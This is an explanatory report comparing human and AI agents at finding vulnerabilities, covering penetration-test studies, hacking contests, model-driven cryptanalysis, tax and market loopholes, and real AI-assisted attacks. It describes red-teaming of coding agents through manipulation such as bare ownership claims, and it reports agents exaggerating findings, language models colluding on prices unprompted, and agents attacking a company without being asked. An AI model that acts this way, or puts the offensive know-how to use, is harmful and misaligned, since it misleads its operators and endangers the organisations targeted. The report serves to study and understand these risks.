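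The participants chose which search to show and already knew how it had ended, so the study probably understates how often people go wrong. *RE-Mind* (Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by giving 33 experts and 39 novices two small programs that none of them had seen. The participants had to read each program's code, without running it, and work out how to make it print a success message. An online tool blurred everything except one short block of instructions at a time, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long.

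| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks never looked at, out of 155 (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after a single look of under two seconds | about 22% | 7% |
| Visits to blocks, including repeats (average) | 1,368 | 4,326 |
| Typical time on the second program | 57 minutes | 210 minutes |

Only 94 of the 155 blocks mattered for the solution, so a perfect reader could have skipped 61. The median expert skipped 24. Experts also wasted about the same share of their time as novices. On the second program, both groups spent between 8% and 9% of their time on functions unrelated to the task. Mantovani and colleagues suggest that novices were so slow on the difficult parts that the time they lost elsewhere was a small share of their total.

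The two studies seem to disagree about the overview. All of Votipka and colleagues' participants wanted one, but the five fastest experts in the later study did not survey the code first. An overview may be worth the time only for a large program. "Overview" can also refer to different activities, such as listing a program's text strings or skimming all its code, which takes much longer.

### Intuition as recognition

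The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions when they have no time to compare options. He found that they usually considered only one plan. Something about the fire reminded them of earlier ones and brought to mind a plausible plan, which they imagined carrying out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they moved on to another only if they couldn't easily fix the first. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

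Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgements are wrong. The two expected to disagree but found that they shared most of their views (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*). They adopted Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition. A cue in the situation gives an expert access to something stored in memory, and that memory provides the answer.

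On this view, an intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse may sense that an infant has an infection before the blood test shows it, because sick infants show early signs that the nurse has seen many times. A stock trader has no such cues to learn, because the price of a share already reflects whatever public information could predict its future price.

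An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right. Kahneman and Klein mention a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so spread the disease he was predicting.

Votipka and colleagues think that people who search for vulnerabilities may make recognition-primed decisions. Fifteen of their 16 participants formed hypotheses by noticing similarities with earlier work. If so, a hacker's suspicion about a piece of code is worth taking seriously. Programmers repeat one another's mistakes, so hackers can learn the cues, and a test often shows within hours whether a suspicion was right.

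The sense that a piece of code is safe probably deserves less trust. Someone who dismisses a function after two seconds seldom learns whether it contained a flaw, so they get little feedback on their mistakes. This is an inference from the theory, and neither study of reverse engineers tested it.

Models may have a similar weakness. They also learn patterns from examples, and they misread the altered vowel function described earlier because it resembled code they had learned. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions come from research on people, and it isn't clear how well they apply to models.

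### Ten professionals on a live network

The most direct comparison so far is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford. Ten professionals and several agents carried out a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses, on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Every participant started with an ordinary student's access, and the professionals worked for up to ten hours each over four days.

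The researchers scored each valid finding on how hard the flaw was to detect (D), how hard it was to exploit (E) and how much harm it could do (W). W ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one.

- Flaw exploited: D + E + W
- Flaw confirmed but not exploited: D − 0.2E + W

If a critical flaw has D = 4 and E = 5, exploiting it earns 4 + 5 + 8 = 17 points, while confirming it without exploiting it earns 4 − 1 + 8 = 11. The rule gives more points for technically difficult work, whereas penetration testers normally focus on whatever is easiest to exploit.

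Lin and colleagues also built their own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model plans the work and gives other agents tasks with tailored instructions, and a separate module checks findings before submission. The researchers tested one version that ran entirely on GPT-5 and another that used a mixture of models.

| Participant | Findings | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
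| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring rule, since it would also have come second on severity alone, and third on either technical complexity or the number of valid findings.

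The scaffold strongly affected the results. Three agents in the table used only GPT-5, and the best scored almost three times as high as the worst. Another agent, Incalmo, also ran on GPT-5 but had to follow a rigid plan of tasks. It got stuck while exploring the network and found nothing. Two other agents refused the task, so their zero scores don't measure their ability.

ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals did. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned a code meaning "OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed this immediately.

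ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found that they could take control of Windows machines through a remote-control web page. ARTEMIS looked up known problems with the product, reported some minor misconfigurations and missed the serious flaw. But working through text commands helped it elsewhere. Six professionals exploited a flaw in a server's management page, but none exploited the same flaw on an older server because its encryption was so outdated that their browsers refused to load the page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older server with a command-line tool.

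The study's abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version, which ran on GPT-5, came seventh, and only 55% of its findings were valid. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Over the ten hours that counted, each valid finding cost about $66 for the second-placed version, $30 for the cheaper one, $87 for the average professional and $46 for the best. These figures exclude the cost of checking reports and of the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

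Lin and colleagues had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests, and each version of ARTEMIS had only one scored run. Ten hours is also short for a penetration test, since most last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Every professional found at least one critical flaw, so the network was not especially secure.

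GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 are also far weaker than the models of late 2026, so an agent built on current models would probably do much better on the same network. The Zero Energy results suggest this, but no human team attempted that range, so the results don't show how people would compare.

### Contests between AI and human teams

Contests provide far more human participants. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams solve security puzzles, often by breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs, and prove each success by submitting a hidden piece of text called a flag. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two such contests that admitted AI agents in March 2025.

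The first competition had 20 challenges that teams could solve on their own computers. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of them, and the best agent came 20th out of 403 teams. The strongest human teams were as fast as the agents. Some of their members attributed their speed to years of practice and knowing the standard techniques, as the recognition theory would predict.

In the second contest, a week later, the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th out of 8,129 teams. An agent that had solved 19 of 20 the week before solved only 5. About two-thirds of the new challenges required interacting with other machines, and its scaffold wasn't designed for that. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents*, Hack The Box, the training company that ran the contests, described the challenges the agents had solved as simple,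 one-step problems and said that humans did far better on those with several steps.

Agents did better on realistic targets later that year. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports on PentestGPT v2, which entered a Hack The Box season with 13 newly released machines and no published solutions. It broke into all eight easy and medium machines and two of the three hard ones, but neither of the two hardest. It ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 participants.

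The largest comparison was NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate, but the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 and the best AI team solved 32, although the top AI teams worked three to four times faster.

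The figure of 3.2 is weak evidence of skill, because anyone could register and many of the human teams may have been beginners. The comparison among the top 5% is fairer, but it includes only six of the 120 AI teams. People also supervised the AI teams, so the contest didn't test agents working alone.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026) tested agents without human help on 17 new challenges written for a university contest. The best agent solved 12 of them for $96.32 and would have come second. Its human opponents were mostly students, many of whom had an AI assistant. The assistant often helped them little because they gave it poor instructions, whereas the autonomous agents wrote their own.

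Work by the research organisation RAND suggests something similar. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier RAND study in which AI assistance gave people no statistically significant advantage on offensive tasks. They found that by April 2026 agents had made offensive cyber abilities much more widely available, even to people with no special expertise. An unskilled person may therefore get more out of an agent by letting it work alone than by directing it.

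Results from the summer of 2026 are mixed. An AI entrant came 18th in the general division at the finals of Codegate, a major hacking contest in South Korea (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). But the security company Tenzai used open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai to win a three-month HackerOne contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies (Metz, *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*). The HackerOne contest is more realistic but harder to interpret, because the winner was a company with its own experts and other entrants could use AI too.

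Strong teams that compete without AI are becoming hard to find. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in another Hack The Box contest that year had designated AI agents. Across the whole contest, though, these agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags. The strongest teams may have been the quickest to adopt agents, so the figures don't show that the agents made them strong.

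### Flaws that human reviewers had missed

Years of human attention did not uncover the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw or the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw. This is weaker evidence against human intuition than it sounds, because nobody knows how many skilled people looked closely at the flawed code.

A case at the security company Forescout offers a clearer comparison. Its researchers used AI models to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, which is widely deployed network software. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one was in code the same laboratory had already analysed by hand without noticing the flaw. Those skilled analysts may still have had less time than the models, or a different goal.

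Such cases also give a one-sided picture. Companies announce the flaws that a model found after people had missed them, but they have little reason to list the flaws that people find in code a model has already searched. When researchers check, they find that both people and models miss things. In Lin and colleagues' study, for example, most of the professionals found the remote-control page, but ARTEMIS didn't.

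### Where the two searches differ

Many comparisons of human and machine hackers rest on evidence about only one of them. The table separates measured contrasts from merely plausible ones.

| Point of comparison | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Choice of target | Measured separately for people and agents |
| Breadth | Observed side by side in one study |
| Persistence | Measured side by side, with models now out of date |
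| Knowing when to stop | Individual cases only |
| Social and organisational context | Plausible only |
| Variety between searchers | Measured separately, on different targets |
| Errors | False alarms measured side by side, misses hardly at all |

People choose targets largely by recognition and leave most of the code unread. Agents seem to need more direction. In *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, Wiz Research and Irregular tested three 2025 models on ten web challenges based on real vulnerabilities. The agents solved nine of the ten, according to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, but a more realistic, less directed version was harder for them.

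Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it then found each of them at least once. So it could carry out the attacks but had failed to recognise where they would work. Human experts rely most on experience for that kind of recognition, but nobody gave the professionals the same hints, so we don't know how much the hints would have helped them.

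ARTEMIS had a clear advantage in breadth. Whenever a scan found something interesting, it sent another agent to investigate and carried on, running up to eight agents at once and nearly three on average. A person has to remember to return to each lead, and one of the best professionals never went back to a vulnerable server they had noted. Other participants later reported that server.

How long an agent keeps searching depends heavily on its scaffold. The professionals kept submitting findings for as long as they worked, while Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS, using some of the same models, ran for 16 hours. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy lasted more than 42 hours, so stopping early is no longer a general weakness of agents.

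Knowing when to stop is harder to assess, because an agent can stop too early or persist too long. ARTEMIS tended to report a minor problem and move on, whereas the best professionals would use it to get further in. Tang and colleagues saw an agent persist too long on a challenge involving a program with a graphical window. The agent's environment had no display, but the agent spent its whole budget trying to make the program run. It solved the challenge after a person told it to read the code instead, supplied a missing file and suggested that it look more widely.

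With occasional help like this, the agent solved two of the five challenges it had failed, enough to move from second place to first. A second attempt without help might have solved some of them too. People also abandon good leads, as the professionals did when their browsers would not open the old server's page. Experienced people may well recognise dead ends sooner, but these examples don't show how often.

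Human attackers may also benefit from knowing how organisations work. Someone who has had an office job can guess which shared folder everybody has forgotten, or which request a busy employee will approve without reading. An agent lacks that experience, although its training data contains many descriptions of office life. The comparisons so far can't show whether this experience gives humans an advantage, because Lin and colleagues prohibited phishing and other deception, and contest puzzles seldom involve an organisation.

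A second searcher adds more when it finds different things from the first. The ten professionals made 69 valid findings, covering 49 different vulnerabilities. Two of these were each found by most of the professionals, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. On average, a professional found 14% of the 49.

Suppose ten people each have a 14% chance of noticing a flaw, independently of one another. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. Ten copies of a model, each with the same 14% chance, would do as well only if they too were independent. If they all missed the same flaws, running ten would be no better than running one.

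Copies of a model vary somewhat, as Cloudflare's repeated runs showed, but whether they vary as much as people with different careers is unknown. Using several models might help. The better version of ARTEMIS did this, but it also used stronger models for most of the work, so its higher score doesn't prove that the variety helped. In Tang and colleagues' contest, agents did better than the human teams at cryptography but worse at reverse engineering, which suggests that people and agents at least fail at different kinds of challenges.

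The clearest data on errors is about false alarms. Of the 71 findings the ten professionals submitted, 69 were valid (97%), compared with 82% and 55% for the two versions of ARTEMIS. Agents have since become more precise, at least where an automatic check can confirm the flaw, but those later results don't include a human group working on the same code.

Precision doesn't count missed flaws for either people or agents, so the professionals' 97% precision doesn't measure how many flaws they missed by relying on intuition.

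## Does the same reasoning work on targets other than ordinary software?

This kind of search can work on anything that has rules, an outcome the rules were meant to prevent, and a quick way to check whether an attempt produced that outcome. Suppose an airline awards points for everything people buy with its credit card, and a shop sells gift cards that customers can return for cash. Someone could buy and return gift cards all day to collect points at no net cost, then check their points balance the next morning to see whether the idea worked. If the airline updated balances only every five years, they could still think up schemes but would learn very little about which ones work.

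### AI agents as targets

Someone who manipulates a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex can do real damage. Much of an agent's behaviour comes from training and instructions in ordinary language, so there may be no faulty line of code to find. But testers can run an agent in a sealed environment, watch what it does and start again with a fresh copy.

The system built by Mao and colleagues has to write down why it expects an attack to succeed before it designs the attack, so it can't invent an explanation afterwards. One of its hypotheses was that the target agent would accept a bare claim of ownership as permission for a privileged action. Seeing the target check the claim would refute the hypothesis. After each test, a separate agent compares what the target did with the hypothesis and marks it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

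The system keeps an explanation only if at least three tests confirm it, including an attack that caused the harmful outcome. It also requires (c + 1)/(n + 2) to be at least 0.6, where c is the number of confirmations and n is the number of conclusive tests. Three confirmations are therefore enough in four conclusive tests (4/6, or 0.67) but not in five (4/7, or 0.57).

Mao and colleagues tested two agents, each running three different models, on three sets of scenarios, for 18 settings in total. The search produced 117 explanations, which the researchers then froze before allowing a single attack attempt on each new case. On average, 47.0% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method, which had also used more attempts during its search.

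Part of that lead comes from a stronger attacking model. The rivals generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max, while Mao and colleagues' system used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. When they reran their system with Qwen against one of the six pairs of agent and model, its average over the three sets of scenarios fell from 60.7% to 52.3%. The best of the four rivals in that comparison averaged 44.3%, so about half the lead remained. On one set of scenarios, replaying published attacks worked slightly better than the new system, so stored attacks are still useful in some cases.

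The written explanations seem to matter. Success on new cases fell by 13.4 percentage points on average when the system no longer had to state what would refute its hypotheses. Mao and colleagues also used the explanations to design repairs that removed the conditions the attacks needed. On one set of scenarios, the repairs cut the success rate by 41.1 points, though about a third of the attacks still worked. That drop is good evidence that many of the explanations were right.

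### The RSA records

Cryptography is even better suited to this search, because its rules are exact and some attacks are very easy to check. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on it being hard to find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. Anyone can check a proposed pair with one multiplication.

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. The previous record, a 250-digit number, had stood since 2020. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, and existing open-source software. Cognition's Devin agents helped adapt the slowest parts to graphics processors, tune the settings and organise the computation. The work took about two weeks and the equivalent of about $414,000 in computing. Lu estimates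 that the most expensive stage cost about a tenth of what it would have with the best previously public methods.

Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored the larger RSA-896 with help from Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026). Neither record threatens the 2,048-bit keys in common use. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 90 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260, according to the standard formula for the sieve's running time, which ignores smaller terms.

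The agents made a known attack more efficient, but people found a more original attack on RSA that autumn. Researchers in San Diego and Nancy found a way to forge signatures without factoring the key, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. For 1,024-bit keys, it cuts the work from about 2⁸⁰ operations to 2⁶⁵, a factor of about 33,000. The attacker needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to unpadded numbers, which most uses of RSA don't offer. The researchers wrote all their code without AI (Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026)).

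### New attacks on ciphers and signatures

Models have also found new attacks. HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, was designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional human guidance, found a much faster attack on HAWK in 60 hours for about $100,000.

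HAWK disguises a lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would help an attacker, but nobody had shown whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. When two copies of the model investigated, one rejected the idea as infeasible while the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The expected work of attacking the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

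HAWK's developers withdrew it from the competition the day after Anthropic's announcement, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team had used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

The new attack built on existing techniques. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that it extends well-known tools and introduces no fundamentally new mathematics. Daan van Gent believes that only one modest step was missing (Universiteit Leiden (2026)). Specialists often think so after seeing the answer, but van Gent had already made progress on attacking HAWK.

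HAWK could be an unusually lucky case, so a wider test is useful. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them from NIST competitions. To succeed, a model had to write a program that won a formally defined game, such as recovering a secret key. The checker then ran the program again with fresh random secrets, so an answer copied from an earlier run would fail.

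The models broke between 32 and 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The researchers found no known practical attacks on the other 142, but each model broke between 6 and 12 of these at full strength. Some of those breaks relied on details the designers had left unspecified. But two models independently recovered the full key of a scheme called SpoC through a design flaw that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had reported.

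Many cryptographic designs seem to fail in how they use a hard problem, even if the problem itself is sound. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) had agents form, test and refine hypotheses about published constructions before a person reviewed the evidence. Eight constructions failed, and he places each failure one level above the mathematical assumption meant to protect the construction. The agents found no attack on three other targets.

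### Attacks that nobody can run

Anthropic's second July result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, took much longer to check than to find. AES is the standard cipher for most internet traffic. It scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer. The best attack on seven rounds had required trying 256 values at one stage. Mythos Preview devised a calculation that gives the same result whichever value is correct, so the attacker doesn't need to guess it. Together with other changes, this made the attack 200 to 800 times faster.

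The model first responded that the problem was hopeless, and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for something worth publishing. It then found the improvement within a week. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that the improvement was correct.

The researchers couldn't run the attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages per second, that would take more than a quadrillion years. When the same model later attacked 13 of the 24 rounds of another cipher, LEA, they could pick a random key and watch the program recover it.

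The lattice results that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 are even further from a practical test. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. At real sizes it is far slower, and Anthropic tried and failed to turn it into a practical threat, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). An independent group of 21 cryptographers estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the standards, as Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports.

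Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Checking the proof takes the place of running the attack and can be just as conclusive. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, which Green says often takes an expert. Even a correct proof doesn't establish how far others can improve the method. The cryptographers expect improvements soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told NPR that he worries technology will eventually exploit the weakness (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

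### Tax codes and markets

The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that AI systems would also find ways around society's rules. He defines a hack as a clever, unintended use of a system that subverts its rules at someone else's expense. A tax code, for example, turns the facts of a person's finances into an amount owed, much as a program turns inputs into an output. Its drafters make mistakes and overlook how provisions interact, and tax lawyers and accountants already search for the resulting gaps.

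Schneier thought the same reasoning would work on other targets only if the rules were in a form a computer could handle and the AI system had a defined goal and feedback on how well it was doing. He therefore expected finance to be among the first targets, and he thought ambiguity would protect most human rules for a while.

*Shelter Check* (2022), by Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, proposed software that would look for tax-avoidance strategies so that the government could block them before anyone used them. The models of the time had trouble with the much easier task of answering questions about statutes. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), the same researchers found that GPT-3 beat earlier systems on an established set of tax questions, but did badly on simple questions about short, invented statutes that it could not have seen in training.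 GPT-3 is far too old for us to infer much about current models from these results.

Automated searches have worked on such rules when researchers built a simulation to supply the feedback. In *Detecting tax evasion* (2016), Hemberg and colleagues used a program without a language model to evolve tax schemes and audit policies against each other, with a known abusive scheme as the test case. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models soon charged above competitive prices, although nobody had told them to collude. Competition law generally targets agreements between firms, so this is close to what Schneier had in mind, because the models produced the outcome the rules were meant to prevent without the conduct they prohibit. But a simulation contains only the responses its makers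 thought of, and a real court or regulator may respond differently.

### How far slow feedback holds the search back

An American tax case illustrates the problem. In 1928, Evelyn Gregory created a company that existed for only a few days so that she could receive some shares at a lower rate of tax. The steps followed the wording of the law, and a tax tribunal ruled for her in 1932. An appeals court reversed that decision in 1934. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935, more than six years after she created the company, because the transaction had no real business purpose.

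An agent looking for tax loopholes could still do much of its work quickly. Software can calculate what the written rules imply for a given set of transactions, and a second model can argue the tax authority's side. Predicting whether a court would accept the result is harder. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent has 1,000 candidate strategies, of which 10 would survive in court, and a model acting as judge approves 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It would approve 9 good strategies and about 50 bad ones, so only about 15% of the approved strategies would hold up. An agent looking for memory errors could test all its candidates with an oracle and discard the bad ones within days, but an agent looking for tax loopholes might wait years for a ruling on even one.

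Tests in court also can't be repeated on a fresh copy of the legal system. A failed attempt alerts the authorities, who may change the rule or look more closely at similar schemes.

In financial markets, a trader knows within moments whether a trade made money, but it can take years to settle whether it was legal. US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with market manipulation in 2015, partly over orders he had placed on the day of the "flash crash" in May 2010. An agent rewarded only for profit would have learned to repeat those trades long before he was charged.

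Slow institutions therefore hinder an agent that has to know whether a scheme is lawful much more than one that only has to profit before anyone objects. They also slow the defence. A software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a legislature may need years to close a loophole, and people can keep using it in the meantime.

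## Has it been used in real attacks?

People have used AI agents to attack real organisations since at least 2025, and in July 2026 agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. Most known cases relied on familiar techniques or flaws that were already public. A few involved a search for something new, though the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

### Known techniques, carried out by a model

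In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and banned the group's accounts over the following ten days.

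The group's operators chose the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen login details and sorted the stolen data. The operators stepped in at a few points, including to approve the move from mapping to attacking and to decide which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

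Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. But the company could see only what the group did with Claude, so the true share would be lower if the operators did some of the work with other tools.

Claude found the flaw in that example by examining an unfamiliar system, so part of the campaign was a search without a template. But the flaw was a well-known type, in which an outsider gets a server to send requests on their behalf, and Claude looked up ways to exploit it. The operation relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools. Claude also sometimes exaggerated its findings, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

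Anthropic has also compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. This is only weak evidence that the attacks contained nothing new, because the categories are broad. For example, exploiting a flaw in a public-facing application counts as a single technique, whether the flaw is ten years old or a zero-day. The catalogue had no category for an agent that plans an attack and changes course by itself, which Anthropic considers distinctive of the most dangerous attackers.

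Similar attacks followed in 2026. That spring, Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, investigated an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the attacker planned, built and ran a campaign that stole thousands of other organisations' login details in under six hours. In November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a freely available set of hacking agents, against banks, governments, healthcare providers and others since at least August.

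ARTEX and similar tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics when a target responds. But John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thinks attackers still mostly target known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

### A zero-day that criminals probably found with AI

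In May 2026, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), several criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. The exploit was a script that got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. An attacker still needed a valid username and password.

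The tool's developer had written a mistaken assumption about trust into the code. This was a logic flaw, so a fuzzer would not have detected it. Finding it required understanding that the code was supposed to enforce the second check and seeing that an exception elsewhere defeated it. Google argues that leading models are increasingly good at this kind of reading.

Google has high confidence that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The script was full of textbook-style explanations and included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the script. It was a logic flaw, which fits Google's explanation, but people also find logic flaws by reading code. Google does not think the criminals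 used its own model, Gemini, so it probably has no record of their requests that could show whether a model found the flaw.

The mass attack may never have happened. Google worked with the tool's developer to get the flaw fixed and thinks it may have stopped the criminals in time. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered the attack too. The case is reasonable evidence that criminals are using AI to look for new flaws, but not that they have profited from one.

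Groups linked to governments are also experimenting. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. Other attackers tried a plug-in built from more than 85,000 vulnerabilities reported to WooYun, a Chinese platform, between 2010 and 2016. The model uses these past cases as examples of what to look for in code it has not seen before, rather than replaying them, so the method is somewhere between matching templates and searching without them.

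### How much exploit_agent has to work out

In September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Two months later, it reported a system called exploit_agent, which it had found on a server left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes how the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without a person in the loop.

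The system works without a template in the sense that it doesn't need a stored exploit, but it gets a lot of help from the update, which shows that the old version contains a flaw, roughly where the flaw is, and what change removes it. If an update changes 400 lines of a 200,000-line application, comparing the two versions cuts the code to examine by a factor of 500. An agent that searches the whole program for a zero-day has to read far more code, and there may be nothing to find.

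An agent that has only the old and updated versions of the code still has to tell the security fix apart from other changes in the update, work out which input would reach the flaw in the old version, and turn that input into a working attack. Other public material can reduce this work. Google's list of useful sources includes release notes, security research and proof-of-concept code, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. An agent that starts with somebody else's proof of concept is close to replaying a template.

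Under Lbath and colleagues' definition of discovery, exploit_agent only validates known flaws, because a security update points it to them. But the same approach could occasionally lead to a zero-day. In an earlier study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. An agent that also attacked the updated version might find what the developers missed, but Google has not reported that exploit_agent did this.

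It is unclear how much damage the system caused. The server held data stolen from victims, and its records suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But Google has not established the number of victims or shown that exploit_agent stole all of the data, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *exploit_agent*. The server also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords, which the operator could have used to steal some of the data. A note in a configuration file called exploit_agent a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it.

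In August 2026, two flaws in PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing, became public. Together, they could let an outsider run code on a PaperCut server without logging in. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports that within four days, attackers had apparently used a language model to develop and test exploits, choose targets and launch a large attack.

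Google expects criminals and governments to carry out sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. AI agents at OpenAI had already carried out an attack of this kind without being asked to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

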